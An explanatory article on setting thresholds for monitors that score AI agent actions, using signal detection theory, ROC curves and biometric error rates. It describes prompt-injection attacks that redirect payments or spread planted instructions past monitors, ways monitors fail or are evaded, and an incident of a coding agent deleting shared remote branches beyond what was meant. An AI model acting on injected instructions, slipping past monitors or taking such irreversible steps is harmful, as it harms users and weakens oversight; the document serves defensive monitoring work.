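# Setting decision thresholds when safe and unsafe agent actions score almost alike

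## What does a decision threshold do, and what does it mean for scores to overlap?

A decision threshold is a cut-off that turns a graded measurement into a choice. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child scoring 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. Psychologists first used signal detection theory, the general account of such cut-offs, to study perception, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, lie detection and industrial inspection.

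The same problem arises with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. Some operators place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor, often another language model, reads each proposed action in context and assesses how risky it is. If the monitor gives a numerical score, someone has to choose the threshold at which the system intervenes. This is easy when harmful actions score high and harmless ones score low, but when both score nearly the same, any threshold will either hold up many harmless actions or let most of the harmful ones through.

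### One action, from proposal to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project, stored either locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion could not be undone.

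In the product Anthropic describes, a monitor checks a command like this before it runs. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow the command. Its first output is a yes or no on whether to block the command.

A yes or no of this kind is based on a number. A language model chooses its next word by computing a raw value for every candidate word, and an engineer with access to those values can compare the one for "unsafe" (u) with the one for "safe" (s). *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers moderating text rather than actions, turns the two values into a probability with the formula e^u / (e^u + e^s). It also describes a model trained to write out a risk score from 0 to 100 directly, and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

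Suppose a monitor for actions used the same scale and gave the branch deletion a 55. If the operator set the threshold at 40, the system would flag the command, but at 60 it would let the command delete the branches, even though the action and its score are the same.

Once an action is flagged, the system can block it outright or escalate it to a person. Anthropic sends the refusal back to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer route, and calls in a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) treat the security decision as the whole path from the evidence to the final effect. The threshold is one step on that path, but it determines which actions get further attention.

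### Counting the errors

A threshold can err by flagging a safe action or by letting an unsafe one pass. Here are some invented counts for a monitor that has scored 1,100 actions.

| | Flagged (at or above the threshold) | Allowed (below it) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe actions | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate, usually called the false-positive rate in the machine-learning literature, is the share of safe actions that score at or above the threshold. Here it is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe actions that score that high, which is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The miss rate is the remaining 30%. A false-alarm budget is the highest false-alarm rate an operator will tolerate. If the budget is 5%, this threshold just meets it.

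Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so none of them changes if unsafe actions become rarer. The base rate, which is the share of all actions that are unsafe, still matters a good deal when choosing the threshold, as does how bad each of the two errors is.

A "5% false-alarm rate" means little unless we know whether it refers to actions or to tasks. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a user whose task stalls cares little which of them set off the alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how quickly false alarms add up. If each safe action independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a task of ten safe actions has a 40% chance of at least one, and a task of twenty has a 64% chance. Independence is a simplification, because real actions within a task resemble one another. Without that assumption, the rate for a ten-action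 task could lie anywhere between 5% and 50%.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a monitor its own pair of rates. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) illustrates this with a small medical data set. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 58 of them in fact normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The ratings overlap because two normal patients received a 5 and three abnormal patients received a 1. If we treat the rating as a score and abnormal as the condition to detect, there are four useful thresholds.

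| Ratings flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 3% (2 of 58) | 65% (33 of 51) |
| 4 and above | 22% (13 of 58) | 86% (44 of 51) |
| 3 and above | 33% (19 of 58) | 90% (46 of 51) |
| 2 and above | 43% (25 of 58) | 94% (48 of 51) |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of rates that one threshold produces. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins these points on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. A monitor that flagged actions at random would trace the diagonal, detecting 5% of unsafe actions at a 5% false-alarm rate, for example. A perfect monitor would reach the top left corner, where it flags every unsafe action and no safe ones.

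The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes all the operating points in one number. Hanley and McNeil show that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This can be checked by comparing each of the 58 normal patients with each of the 51 abnormal ones, which makes 2,958 pairs. If a pair counts as 1 when the abnormal patient has the higher rating, a half when the two tie and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.893. A value of 0.5 means that the scores do no better than chance at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, and 1 means that every unsafe case ranks above every safe one. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold and no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

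That last property makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to running one. AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, while an operator uses a single point on it, usually at the far left, where false alarms are few.

### Two bell curves

A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Let the scores of safe actions follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the scores of unsafe actions follow a curve of the same shape whose mean lies further to the right, at d′. This distance, pronounced "d-prime", is the separation between the two kinds of action, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov set out the arithmetic. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then for a threshold t:

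- false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)
- AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

A false-alarm budget fixes t without any data on unsafe actions. For a budget of 1%, t must be 2.33, since 1% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. For 5%, t is 1.64. The share of unsafe actions caught at that threshold then depends only on d′.

| | d′ = 3 (little overlap) | d′ = 0.5 (heavy overlap) |
|---|---|---|
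| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 75% | 3.4% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 91% | 12.6% |

With d′ = 3, the monitor is useful because it detects 75% of unsafe actions while flagging only 1% of safe ones. With d′ = 0.5, it detects about 3% of unsafe actions if it can flag 1% of safe ones, and about 13% if it can flag 5%. Random flagging would detect 1% and 5%, so the monitor does better, but few operators would consider the improvement worthwhile. To detect 75% of unsafe actions with these scores, the operator would have to flag about 57% of all safe actions.

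Changing the threshold t cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. In the table, lowering it from 2.33 to 1.64 also flags every action that scores between those two values, safe or unsafe. For d′ = 0.5, that band contains 4% of the safe actions and about 9% of the unsafe ones, so the miss rate falls and the false-alarm rate rises. Raising the threshold does the reverse. How much one error rate rises for a given fall in the other depends on the threshold's position along the curve.

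In the two-curve model, a more elaborate rule based on the score alone, such as flagging several separate bands of scores, cannot do better than a single threshold. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, which *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) invokes for a guard model, a monitor for prompts and responses. The lemma uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how often unsafe cases produce that score divided by how often safe ones do. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, none detects more unsafe cases than the test that flags cases whose ratio exceeds a cut-off. In the two-curve model the ratio is e^(d′t − d′²/2), which rises steadily with the score t, so flagging cases whose ratio exceeds a cut-off is the same as flagging every case whose score exceeds one threshold.

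Improvement has to come from changing the score curves, because moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for another. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* explains this with a radiologist looking for tumours. A doctor who worries about missed cancers says "yes" more readily than one who worries about needless surgery, so the two make different mistakes from the same scan. A second kind of scan adds information, which either moves the average scores further apart or shrinks the spread around each average. Either change reduces the overlap and gives the doctor a better set of operating points to choose from.

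The model is an idealisation. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal standard deviations is particularly doubtful, and that d′ changes with the threshold when the standard deviations differ. Hanley and McNeil report that bell curves fit data from perception experiments and medical imaging reasonably well, but this may not hold for agent monitors.

A result from Gao shows how inaccurate the bell-curve model can be. Gao tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted malicious instructions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922. Two equal bell curves with that AUROC would lie about two standard deviations apart, and a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect about 64% of unsafe actions. At the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to keep false alarms within 5%, the probe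 detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

Some of the discrepancy may arise because the AUROC ranked single attempts, while the budget applied to cases of ten attempts each. There were also only 38 cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, and Gao labels the result as insufficiently supported. Still, an operator who relied on the AUROC of 0.922 to predict performance at the 5% operating point would have been badly misled. Performance under a tight budget depends on the few safe actions with the highest scores, and these have little effect on AUROC, which depends on how the bulk of the scores are ordered.

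### Two meanings of "calibration"

In writing about monitors, "calibration" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Gao uses it to mean setting a threshold on one set of examples, called the calibration set, before testing that threshold on another.

In its other meaning, calibration concerns probabilities. A monitor has good probability calibration if 30% of the actions to which it assigns a 30% chance of being unsafe are unsafe, and likewise for every other probability. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures departures from this with the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by assigned probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average assigned probability and the share of predictions that were correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Ding and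 colleagues use the word "calibration" both ways in one paper, for a risk score whose size is meant to track severity and for a threshold chosen on a small labelled sample.

Good probability calibration does not reduce the overlap between safe and unsafe scores. If the scores in the earlier d′ = 0.5 example are converted into perfectly calibrated probabilities, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, an average safe action receives a 47% chance of being unsafe and an average unsafe action 53%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor still detects 3.4% of unsafe actions. A monitor that assigned 98% to every safe action and 99% to every unsafe one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would produce no errors. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

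In practice, too, better calibration does not always come with better ranking. The guard model that Lek and colleagues built had an expected calibration error of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for a competitor, Qwen3Guard, but its average on a threshold-free measure of ranking was close to but below the best. Better-calibrated probabilities help when an operator wants to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, because that calculation starts from a probability.

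## Why do monitors give safe and unsafe agent actions nearly the same score?

Safe and unsafe actions may appear to score alike for any of three reasons, and moving the threshold fixes only the third. First, the monitor may lack a fact that distinguishes the actions, such as whether a manager approved a payment, in which case it needs that fact. Second, it may have the fact but produce a score that tracks something other than safety, in which case it needs a different score. Third, the scores may separate the actions well while the threshold lies outside the gap between them, so the monitor flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

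### When the deciding fact is missing

The same action can be routine under one policy and a breach under another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that a monitor cannot judge such actions reliably without the policy. In the proof, the monitor reads identical text in two situations, but a policy missing from the text permits the action in one and forbids it in the other. A deterministic monitor makes the same decision both times, so it is wrong once. Randomizing does not help, because a monitor that allows the action with probability p is right with probability p when the action is permitted and 1 − p when it is forbidden, which averages to one half for any p.

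Xiao illustrated the proof with 64 pairs of tasks about summarizing contact details. Within each pair, the task, the retrieved details and the proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical, and only the outside policy differed. A rule that ignored the policy got 64 of the 128 decisions right, and a rule that used it got all 128. These figures follow from the way Xiao built the pairs, so they don't measure how well real monitors read policies. They do show that the errors come from leaving the policy out of the input, so neither a larger model nor a better threshold can fix them.

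For pairs like these, the safe and unsafe score curves coincide, so d′ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. Most workloads will contain only some such pairs, but these still limit the detection rate. Suppose that 40% of unsafe actions and 40% of safe ones belong to indistinguishable pairs, and that the monitor classifies every other action correctly. If the false-alarm rate can be at most 1%, the monitor can flag at most 2.5% of the safe members of those pairs, and therefore 2.5% of the unsafe members, which limits its overall detection rate to 61%.

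The missing fact is often whether the action is permitted. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that a system should determine at every step who issued the command, whether the overall task is sanctioned, whether the action serves that task, and whether information flows only to those allowed to see it. The text of a command seldom answers all four questions. A line of code that exports a customer list looks the same whether or not the person who asked for it is allowed to see the list.

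Sometimes whether an action is safe depends on a record that the monitor could look up. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents that work with company systems. It pairs two versions of a company, one that permits a request and one that prohibits the same request. The agent receives identical inputs in both until it queries the record that shows whether the request is permitted. It has to check that record first to finish the permitted task without committing a violation in the other version. A monitor with the same inputs would also have to fetch the record before scoring the action.

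In other cases, the deciding fact isn't recorded anywhere. When a user in Anthropic's incident log asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the safety of the action depended on whether the user meant the remote ones. Only the user knew, so the remedy was to ask. Claude Code's classifier does miss some overeager actions.

### When the monitor has the evidence

Xiao's proof applies only when the monitor lacks the evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that have it. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the operation the same, including the amount and recipient, across four contexts. The operation is lawful in two of them and forbidden in the other two. For example, a refund is lawful while an employee holds an active delegation and forbidden after the delegation is revoked. A monitor that has only learned to treat refunds as risky gets half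 of the contexts wrong.

Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 contexts using the same policy, request and evidence that the monitors would see, and all three agreed on 186. The test set consisted of 40 of the scenarios, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden contexts. Jing and colleagues ran eight configurations on it. Any output without a usable decision blocked the operation.

| Configuration | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Lawful operations allowed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
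|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two configurations judged all 160 contexts correctly. One was a general-purpose model that reasoned before answering, and the other was a guard model that applies whatever written policy it receives. The operation was the same in the lawful and forbidden contexts, so monitors can judge identical-looking actions differently when given the authorization evidence.

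If the 80 forbidden contexts were independent, a run without errors would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.7%. They come from 40 scenarios, so they are not independent, and the true rate could be higher. Each context also laid out the relevant grants and revocations, which a monitor in live use might have to find for itself.

A harder test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, whose own software supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time and Safeguard 84.2%. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. In one, an employee called Diana wanted to view an expense she had submitted. The policy let submitters edit expenses and let editors view them, which implied that Diana could view hers, but Safeguard failed to combine the two rules.

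### When the score measures something else

Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard as a control because it sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content. It received the evidence about permission, but none of its categories cover permission, and it allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. For example, an orderly request for an unauthorized refund contains no offensive or dangerous text for it to flag.

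The mismatch can be harder to spot when the score was designed for agents. Ahad and colleagues studied a score meant to catch indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent will read. The score measures what drove a proposed action by testing how much support the action loses under a language model when the user's request is removed from the context, and then when each piece of outside text is removed. An action that depends more on outside text than on the user's request looks like an attack.

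Legitimate work depends on outside text too. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent has to look it up with a banking tool, so the payment depends on what the tool returns. If an attacker's text redirects the payment to Mallory, that payment also depends on what a tool returned, but the user authorized only the payment to Alice.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases to measure how the score responds to each kind of change. There were six cases each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. Within a case, they held fixed the user's permission, the value the action needed, the exact action and its intended effect. They changed only whether the value came from the user's message or from a legitimate tool. Separately, they scored an unauthorized version of the action, such as a payment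 to Mallory. They computed the scores with two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B. In the original, lower scores are more suspicious, but this report reverses the signs so that higher scores are more suspicious.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise in score when only the source changed (95% interval) | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 1.01 (0.88 to 1.15) |
| Mean rise from the authorized to the unauthorized action (95% interval) | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.77) | 0.46 (0.25 to 0.68) |
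| Cases in which the change of source raised the score | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Cases in which the unauthorized action scored higher | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

On average, the harmless change of source raised the score more than twice as much as the real violation did. The single value whose source had changed accounted for 99.7% of the change in score with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. The score therefore tracked the origin of the information, as designed, but that origin does not determine whether an action is permitted.

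The scores still contain some information about violations. Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold and found that, with no authorized actions flagged, Llama's scores could catch 12 of 48 unauthorized actions (25%) and Gemma's could catch 18 of 48 (37.5%). The published method they were reconstructing uses a threshold of zero. At that threshold, Llama's scores caught 36 of the 48 unauthorized actions but also flagged 30 of 48 authorized ones. Gemma's caught 44 unauthorized actions and flagged 35 authorized ones.

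The zero-false-alarm figures probably overstate how well the score works, because Ahad and colleagues chose those thresholds using the same cases on which they counted detections. The cases were also constructed, with unauthorized actions supplied to the scorer rather than chosen by an agent. But the harmless pattern also occurs in ordinary tasks. Among 29 consequential decisions in a benchmark without attacks, the user's message was the dominant support in 75% of cases when the user had given the needed value and in 17% when the agent had to look it up.

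A monitor that reasons about the text in words can fail in a similar way. Ahad and colleagues gave the same cases to AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to whatever text influenced the action. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 of each, whether the agent had obeyed that text or ignored it and done as the user asked.

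Other monitors score text by its wording. Xiao examined a classifier that scores how closely an agent's reply resembles the documents it retrieved, on the theory that malicious instructions spread by copying themselves. When users of two agent models asked for quotations or reused templates, 123 replies contained the full requested text, and the classifier flagged all of them at its default threshold. But it gave a probability of only 0.013 to a reworded reply that led two further agents to carry out a planted instruction. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that scores for user requests depend on how bluntly someone states a harmful aim. Even with the threshold loosened to a 10% false-alarm rate, monitors caught a larger share of the requests that the protected model refuses than of those it answers.

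### When the threshold is in the wrong place

Even when safe and unsafe scores are well separated, a misplaced threshold can produce error rates as bad as if the scores coincided. In the bell-curve model with d′ = 3, a threshold of 1.5 lies midway between the safe mean of 0 and the unsafe mean of 3, and the false-alarm and miss rates are both about 7%. If a change in the monitor's input adds 5 to every score, the means move to 5 and 8 but the threshold stays at 1.5, so the monitor flags more than 99.9% of safe actions. AUROC is still 0.98, because the order of the scores has not changed.

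In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed a shift with much the same effect. They trained probes on the internal activity of language models that were judging whether to allow or block an action, then applied the same probes to those models while they were choosing what to do next. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe actions left unflagged, and a monitor that guesses scores 50%.

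| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 52.1% | 92.4% |

The Qwen and Gemma probes ranked every unsafe state above every safe one, but their decisions were useless. Their balanced accuracy was 50%, which is possible with a perfect ranking only if the threshold flags every action or none. Chen and colleagues kept the probes unchanged and reset only the threshold. In each of five rounds, they chose the new threshold using 12 scenarios and tested it on another 48.

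Operators can't count on rankings this clean, because the figures come from selected layers of each model and from scenario types included in the probe's training data. On types held out of training, the best AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, so part of the error there came from overlap between safe and unsafe scores that no threshold could remove.

Retraining can make a threshold unsuitable too. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) concerns language models that predict the outcomes of actions. Actions are rejected based on a threshold on the predicted probability. A threshold of 0.23 suited the original model, which wrongly rejected 1.7% of cases. After one kind of further training, the same threshold led to wrong rejections in about 13% of cases, and the suitable threshold had risen to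 between 0.42 and 0.46. The wrong rejections left the retrained model's utility 3.2 percentage points below that of a model trained by another method. Resetting both models' thresholds removed the deficit.

### When the scores leave no room for a threshold

Resetting a threshold requires scores that take intermediate values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before judging whether a reply is harmful. The guard placed 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. With false alarms held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

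Extreme scores do no harm as long as unsafe cases still rank above safe ones, but they become a problem when safe cases also score at the very top. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens by stopping a model at successive points in its reasoning and recording the probability of "unsafe" it would have given at each. For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

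Chegini and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe text. With reasoning, it caught 77% of unsafe cases at its default threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. If the cases flagged with reasoning at the default threshold had all tied, meeting the 1% limit would have meant keeping about one flag in fifteen at random, which would have caught about 5% of unsafe cases. The scores therefore still helped to separate unsafe from safe text among the flagged cases, but only a little.

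Reasoning nevertheless improved overall accuracy, so an operator who compared the two versions by accuracy would have picked the one that does worse under a tight budget. This is consistent with the reasoning model's perfect result in the authorization test by Jing and colleagues, who recorded yes-or-no decisions and did not try to move a threshold. A monitor can make good decisions at its default setting even when no other setting is useful.

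How the operator obtains the score also matters. Chegini and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence in words gave a detection rate of zero at 1% false alarms on several data sets, and that using the probabilities of the answer words worked much better. Even those probabilities can cluster near 0 and 1. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which covers agents with long-term memory, Qwen's verdict probabilities varied enough to support a tuned threshold, but Gemma's and Llama's did not. The researchers checked whether truncated probabilities in their records caused the clustering. Substituting exact values changed none of 120 Gemma decisions and one of 33 Qwen decisions, so they attributed the clustering to the models. An operator with this problem may have to change the model or combine scores. Chegini and colleagues combined their classifier's scores with and without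 reasoning and kept most of the benefit of both versions.

### How to tell the causes apart

An operator needs a labelled sample of safe and unsafe actions, and should first check that the blocks in it reflect the monitor's judgment and not formatting errors. In one set-up that Jing and colleagues tested, a monitor allowed only 10 of 80 lawful operations, which looks like severe overlap between safe and unsafe scores. The cause was that 125 of its 160 answers did not fit the required format, and each of those blocked the operation. After the researchers forced the output into the right format, the monitor allowed 71 of the lawful operations and still allowed no forbidden ones.

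Each stage of a multi-stage system needs to be checked separately. Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard, which passes some actions automatically and reviews the rest, blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The review stage did distinguish between the two, blocking 85% of the unauthorized actions that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. But the automatic stage had already passed 138 of the 240 unauthorized actions, compared with 70 of the 240 authorized ones.

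Next, the operator can check whether the problem lies in the scores or in the threshold. If the scores are available, the operator can compute AUROC and plot the score distributions of safe and unsafe actions. If AUROC is high but the error rates are poor, the threshold is probably misplaced, which the operator can confirm by resetting it on part of the sample and testing it on the rest. If the error rates are still poor, the plot may show that the share of safe actions with the maximum score exceeds the false-alarm budget, which can happen even when AUROC is high.

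With only yes-or-no decisions, two rates can still do the job. Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0. Under the equal bell-curve model:

- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and a higher c means an action must score higher to be flagged. Suppose a monitor's false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%. If its detection rate also falls, from 70% to 53%, d′ stays at about 1.4 while c rises from 0.16 to 0.60, so only the threshold has moved. If the detection rate stays at 70%, d′ rises to 1.8, so the monitor has become better at telling safe and unsafe actions apart.

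Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, point out that the false-alarm rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. They had language models check mathematical solutions and found that placing a finished example of checking and repairing earlier in the context cut false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The improvement came with a shift in c, which was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations, and no detectable change in d′. Their test for d′ was only half as sensitive as their test for c, so it could have missed a small gain.

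If the scores themselves overlap, the operator can check whether the input contained enough evidence to decide. People who know the policy can be given exactly what the monitor read, with the labels hidden, and asked to sort the actions. The annotators in the authorization test did this and agreed on 93% of contexts, which shows that the evidence there was nearly always sufficient. If informed people disagree or can only guess, the monitor needs more evidence. The operator can then add the missing policy or record and score the same actions again to see whether the monitor can use the added evidence.

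If people can sort the actions and the monitor cannot, its score depends on something other than safety. The operator can identify the cause with matched cases like those of Ahad and colleagues. These change one harmless feature at a time, such as the source of a value, the politeness of the wording or the amount of quoted text, so the operator can compare how far each change moves the score with how far a real violation does. A feature that moves the score as far as a violation does is a likely source of the overlap. The order of these last two checks matters, because a monitor like Qwen3Guard will barely respond to added evidence, and an operator who added evidence first might wrongly conclude that the original evidence was complete.

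## What is the equal error rate, and why do biometric systems seldom run at it?

Engineers who build biometric systems have long had to choose thresholds for scores that overlap. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the phone compares a new image with one stored earlier and computes a comparison score, which is higher when the images are more alike. The phone accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold. This task is called verification. Errors occur because two images of one person sometimes score lower than images of two different people.

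Researchers often summarize a verification system by its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false accept rate equals the false reject rate. Operators usually choose a different threshold, for reasons that are also relevant to setting one for an agent monitor.

### Translating between biometrics and agents

In a genuine attempt, a person claims their own identity, while in an impostor attempt they claim someone else's. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the system wrongly accepts because they score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects because they score below the threshold.

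| Biometric verification | Agent monitor |
|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | Safe action |
| Impostor attempt | Unsafe action |
| False match (impostor accepted) | Miss (unsafe action allowed) |
| False non-match (genuine user rejected) | False alarm (safe action blocked) |
| A high score leads to acceptance | A high score leads to a flag |

The last row is easy to overlook. Raising the threshold makes a face verifier stricter, but it makes a monitor more lenient.

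The terms "false alarm" and "miss" also have opposite meanings in speaker verification and agent monitoring. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice in speaker verification, where a false alarm is an accepted impostor and a miss is a rejected genuine user. For an agent monitor, a false alarm is a safe action that gets flagged, and a miss is an unsafe action that doesn't. An engineer who took a 1% false-alarm rate from a paper on speaker verification and applied it to an agent monitor would limit flagged safe actions instead of missed unsafe ones.

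Some documents use the terms false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) instead. These are measured per transaction, in which a person may get several tries before the system decides. The difference resembles the one between false alarms per action and false alarms per task.

### Where the two error rates meet

As the threshold of a monitor rises, the false-alarm rate falls and the miss rate climbs, so at some point the two must cross. In the model of two equal bell curves, the crossing is easy to find. The false-alarm rate, 1 − Φ(t), equals Φ(−t) because the curve is symmetrical, and the miss rate is Φ(t − d′). Setting them equal gives:

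- Φ(−t) = Φ(t − d′)
- −t = t − d′
- t = d′/2

The threshold therefore lies midway between the two means, and the equal error rate is Φ(−d′/2). For d′ = 3 this is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. For d′ = 0.5 it is Φ(−0.25), or 40%, which is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Real scores seldom follow a known formula, so researchers count the errors at each threshold and look for the point where the two rates cross. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that a finite sample may contain no threshold at which the rates are exactly equal. In the CT ratings collected by Hanley and McNeil, for example, flagging only the patients rated 5 gives a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 35%. Flagging those rated 4 as well gives 22% and 14%. Drawing straight lines between these points puts the equal error rate at about 18%, but no cut-off on the five-point scale produces it. A hospital would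 have to flag everyone rated 5 and a random 79% of those rated 4. A monitor whose scores cluster at a few values has the same problem, since its published equal error rate may describe a setting that the operator can't select.

### Plotting small error rates

Small error rates are hard to tell apart on an ordinary ROC curve. Suppose two systems have false accept rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. If the horizontal axis is 10 centimetres long, their points lie less than a tenth of a millimetre apart horizontally, although the first system accepts ten times as many impostors as the second.

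The detection error tradeoff (DET) plot solves this by stretching the axes. It plots one error rate against the other, so better systems lie towards the bottom left. It places each rate x at z(x), where z is the inverse of Φ. A rate of 50% falls at 0, 10% at −1.28, 1% at −2.33, 0.1% at −3.09 and 0.01% at −3.72. On these axes, the gap between 0.1% and 0.01% is about half as wide as the gap between 50% and 10%.

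The stretching also turns the curves of the bell-curve model into straight lines. For a monitor with threshold t, z(false-alarm rate) = −t and z(miss rate) = t − d′, and adding the two gives:

- z(false-alarm rate) + z(miss rate) = −d′

Changing the threshold moves the operating point along this line, and better separation shifts the whole line towards the bottom left. The equal error rate is where the line crosses the diagonal, because both error rates are the same there. If the two bell curves have different widths, the slope changes but the line stays straight. A bend in the plot therefore suggests that the scores don't follow bell curves and that d′ may be unreliable.

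Some evaluators use logarithmic axes for the same purpose. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the head of face-recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plots FMR from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million because systems in use operate at such low rates.

### What the equal error rate is good for

*Human Identity Verification based on Heart Sounds* (2011) chooses a measure that doesn't depend on the application, because a researcher who has built a new kind of verifier doesn't know whether it will guard a bank vault or a gym locker. Like AUROC, the equal error rate requires no costs or base rate and depends only on the order of the scores. It measures how much the two sets of scores overlap. Kinnunen and colleagues report that it remains among the most widely used measures in biometrics research, despite acknowledged shortcomings.

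It also has a less familiar meaning, which Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, derive for voice recognition. Translated to a monitor, let p be the base rate of unsafe actions. The share of all decisions that are wrong is then:

- total error rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

At the equal-error threshold, the total error rate equals the EER whatever the base rate p is. An operator who knows p can usually do better by choosing a threshold to suit it. If unsafe actions are rare, for instance, a higher threshold avoids many false alarms but adds a few misses. Brümmer and colleagues show that the error rate at the best threshold is never higher than the EER, and equals it only at the least favourable base rate. For two equal bell curves, that base rate is one half, so the EER describes a worst case in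 which the operator has no idea whether the next action is safe.

### Why it is a poor setting

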